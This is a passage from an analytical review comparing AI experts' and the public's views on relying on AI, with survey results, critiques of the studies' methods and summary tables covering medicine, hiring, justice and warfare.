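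Experts' confidence in companies also varies by employer. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. This 21-point difference is far larger than the 4-point difference between experts as a whole and the public. People in industry may know more about their companies' safeguards, but they also have a financial interest in thinking well of their employers. A study that recruits AI experts only from companies, or only from universities, could therefore reach a different conclusion about how experts compare with the public.

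### Comparing 71 uses and effects of AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them living in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public about what AI might do within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of 71 one-sentence scenarios on how likely they were, how risky they would be for the participant personally, how useful they would be, and how positive or negative they would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

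On average, experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5), and gave the scenarios a higher overall value (−4 against −20). The table shows the scenarios that come closest to relying on an AI system's decisions.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Value, experts | Value, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 61 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
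| decides on medical treatments | 39 | −15 | 13 | 46 |
| flies and lands airplanes by itself | 44 | −7 | −13 | 37 |
| decides who gets an important loan | −17 | −33 | 29 | 42 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | −22 | −46 | 56 | 58 |
| administers justice | −12 | −43 | 40 | 65 |
| determines warfare | −45 | −51 | 72 | 66 |
| supervises behaviour in public | −51 | −22 | 62 | 46 |

Experts and the public ranked the 71 scenarios similarly, with a correlation of 0.855 between their average value ratings. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so chance probably makes the measured correlation somewhat lower than the true one. Both groups preferred AI in medicine to AI in hiring or the courts and strongly opposed it in war.

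Brauner and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of agreement and legal and political decisions as examples of tension. Experts and the public both welcomed AI diagnosis, but their ratings of its value differed by 45 points, compared with 31 for justice and 21 for political decisions. The gap on justice was larger for usefulness, which experts rated at 22 and the public at −26.

Experts objected more than the public to AI that supervises people's behaviour in public, and they saw more risk in it, so they aren't simply more positive about AI in general. The reasons for the gaps between the groups also vary by use. In hiring, the groups saw almost the same risk, but the public considered AI much less useful. In aviation, they disagreed about both risk and usefulness.

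### Do AI experts give risk less weight?

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight in their overall judgment than the public does. Only one of their two analyses of the data clearly supports this.

The first analysis compares people. An expert who sees 10 points more risk in AI than another expert, but the same benefit, rates its value about 2.0 points lower on average. Among the public, the difference is 3.6 points. The second analysis compares scenarios. When one scenario seems 10 points riskier than another but equally beneficial, experts rate its value 4.8 points lower and the public 5.0 points lower.

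Weighting disagreement is about how judgments change from case to case, so the comparison of scenarios is more relevant here. It suggests that risk counts about equally for both groups. Benefits may count slightly more for experts. When a scenario seems 10 points more useful, experts value it 8.0 points more and the public values it 7.1 points more. Given the published standard errors, this difference could be due to chance.

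The groups' different perceptions of risk and benefit are enough to account for the whole gap in value. In the researchers' combined model of the two groups, the public would value AI about 4 points more than experts do if it saw the same risks and benefits. This is evidence for belief disagreement, but people who dislike AI may rate its risks as high because they dislike it. The risk question also asked about danger to the respondent personally, and an AI researcher may face less danger than an office clerk whose job AI could take over. The two could then agree on the facts about AI and still give different answers.

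Careless respondents may have affected some results. Experts gave "AI destroys humanity" a value of −81, while the public gave it −43. It is hard to believe that the public minds extinction only half as much. Random answers average zero on this scale, so carelessness would make the public's views look milder. Some people may also avoid the ends of a scale. Carelessness in the public sample could also explain why the experts' ratings covered a wider range, which the researchers take as a sign of more nuanced judgment. But it can't explain why experts welcomed AI that decides on medical treatments while the public opposed it, because random answers don't turn a positive average into a negative one.

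The two samples also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so words such as "risk" and "useful" may have meant slightly different things to the two groups. Men made up 78 per cent of the experts and 48 per cent of the public, and the median ages were 36.5 and 51. The researchers found experts through their own networks and published email addresses, and asked them to forward the invitation, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to take part.

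### How recruitment and self-interest affect the gap

Convenience samples can considerably change the size of the gap between experts and the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and companies and 212 members of the public in 2025. They recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. In this sample, 33 per cent of practitioners and 10 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for society in the long run. The Pew figures for a similar question were 56 and 17 per cent.

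Experts were more optimistic than the public in both surveys, but the gap was 23 points in one and 39 in the other. The two groups of experts also differed from each other by 23 points, as much as practitioners differed from the public in the survey by Loakman and Lin. Most of their respondents were Europeans and answered a year later, so there are several possible reasons. In any case, neither gap is a good estimate of how AI experts in general differ from the public. (Thirty per cent of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI, though these people did not answer significantly differently from the rest.)

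Self-interest is easiest to see in Loakman and Lin's question about training data. Thirty-one per cent of practitioners thought companies should be able to train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. The researchers note a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners' careers may benefit from easier access to data while members of the public may fear for their jobs. Still, most practitioners (64 per cent) opposed training without consent.

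Respondents' own interests could also influence their answers in a study of acceptable reliance. An engineer who sells triage systems benefits if hospitals accept unchecked reliance on them, which would threaten the job of a nurse who checks their output. Researchers can ask respondents about such interests and compare, for example, engineers who build medical AI with engineers who build computer games.

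Among people in the same situation, those who report knowing more about AI also tend to view it more favourably. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 79.7 per cent of the 202 patients who called themselves AI experts had a positive attitude to hospitals and clinics that use AI for diagnosis, compared with 46.2 per cent of the 1,616 who said they knew nothing about AI. The odds of a positive attitude were about 4.6 times as high among the self-described experts, and 4.8 times as high after adjustment for other patient characteristics, so those characteristics don't seem to explain the gap. It is less clear whether knowledge makes people more favourable, because people who like AI are also more likely to learn about it, and some may overstate their expertise.

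Researchers could test whether AI experts and the public disagree about acceptable reliance by giving both groups the claims vignettes and leaving out the system's accuracy for a random part of each group. If the two groups' answers differ less among people who read the accuracy figures, part of the difference comes from different beliefs about how often AI is right.

### The comparisons side by side

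The table lists the studies that asked experts and the public the same or nearly the same questions. In the Swedish survey, the two groups could differ in how they weigh considerations or in what they believe. In the malpractice experiment, they differ mainly in how lenient they are. The gaps between AI experts and the public seem to come largely from different beliefs about AI.

| Study | Experts | Judgment asked | Agreement | Disagreement |
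|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvidsson and colleagues | Physicians in Sweden | How many cases an AI system may miss or refer unnecessarily | AI must outperform humans; at most 50 unnecessary chest pain referrals per 100 | Physicians allow 5 missed emergencies per 100, the public none |
| Tacconelli and colleagues | Physicians at German academic hospitals | Whether a careful physician could have followed or rejected AI advice | Following standard advice is more reasonable than rejecting it | Physicians are more lenient in every case |
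| Tamori and colleagues | Doctors in Japan | Attitudes to AI that diagnoses and treats without a doctor | Concern about accountability; need for legislation | Doctors are slightly more willing to use it |
| McClain and colleagues | Authors and presenters at AI conferences | Expectations and concerns about AI | Want more control; worry about errors, bias and weak regulation | Experts expect far more benefit |
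| Brauner and colleagues | Academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany | Likelihood, risk, benefit and value of 71 scenarios | Similar ranking of scenarios; opposition to AI in war | Experts see less risk and more benefit, especially in medicine and aviation |
| Loakman and Lin | AI practitioners in universities and companies | Effect of AI on society; use of training data | Majorities oppose training on data without consent | Practitioners are less negative about AI and more often accept such training |
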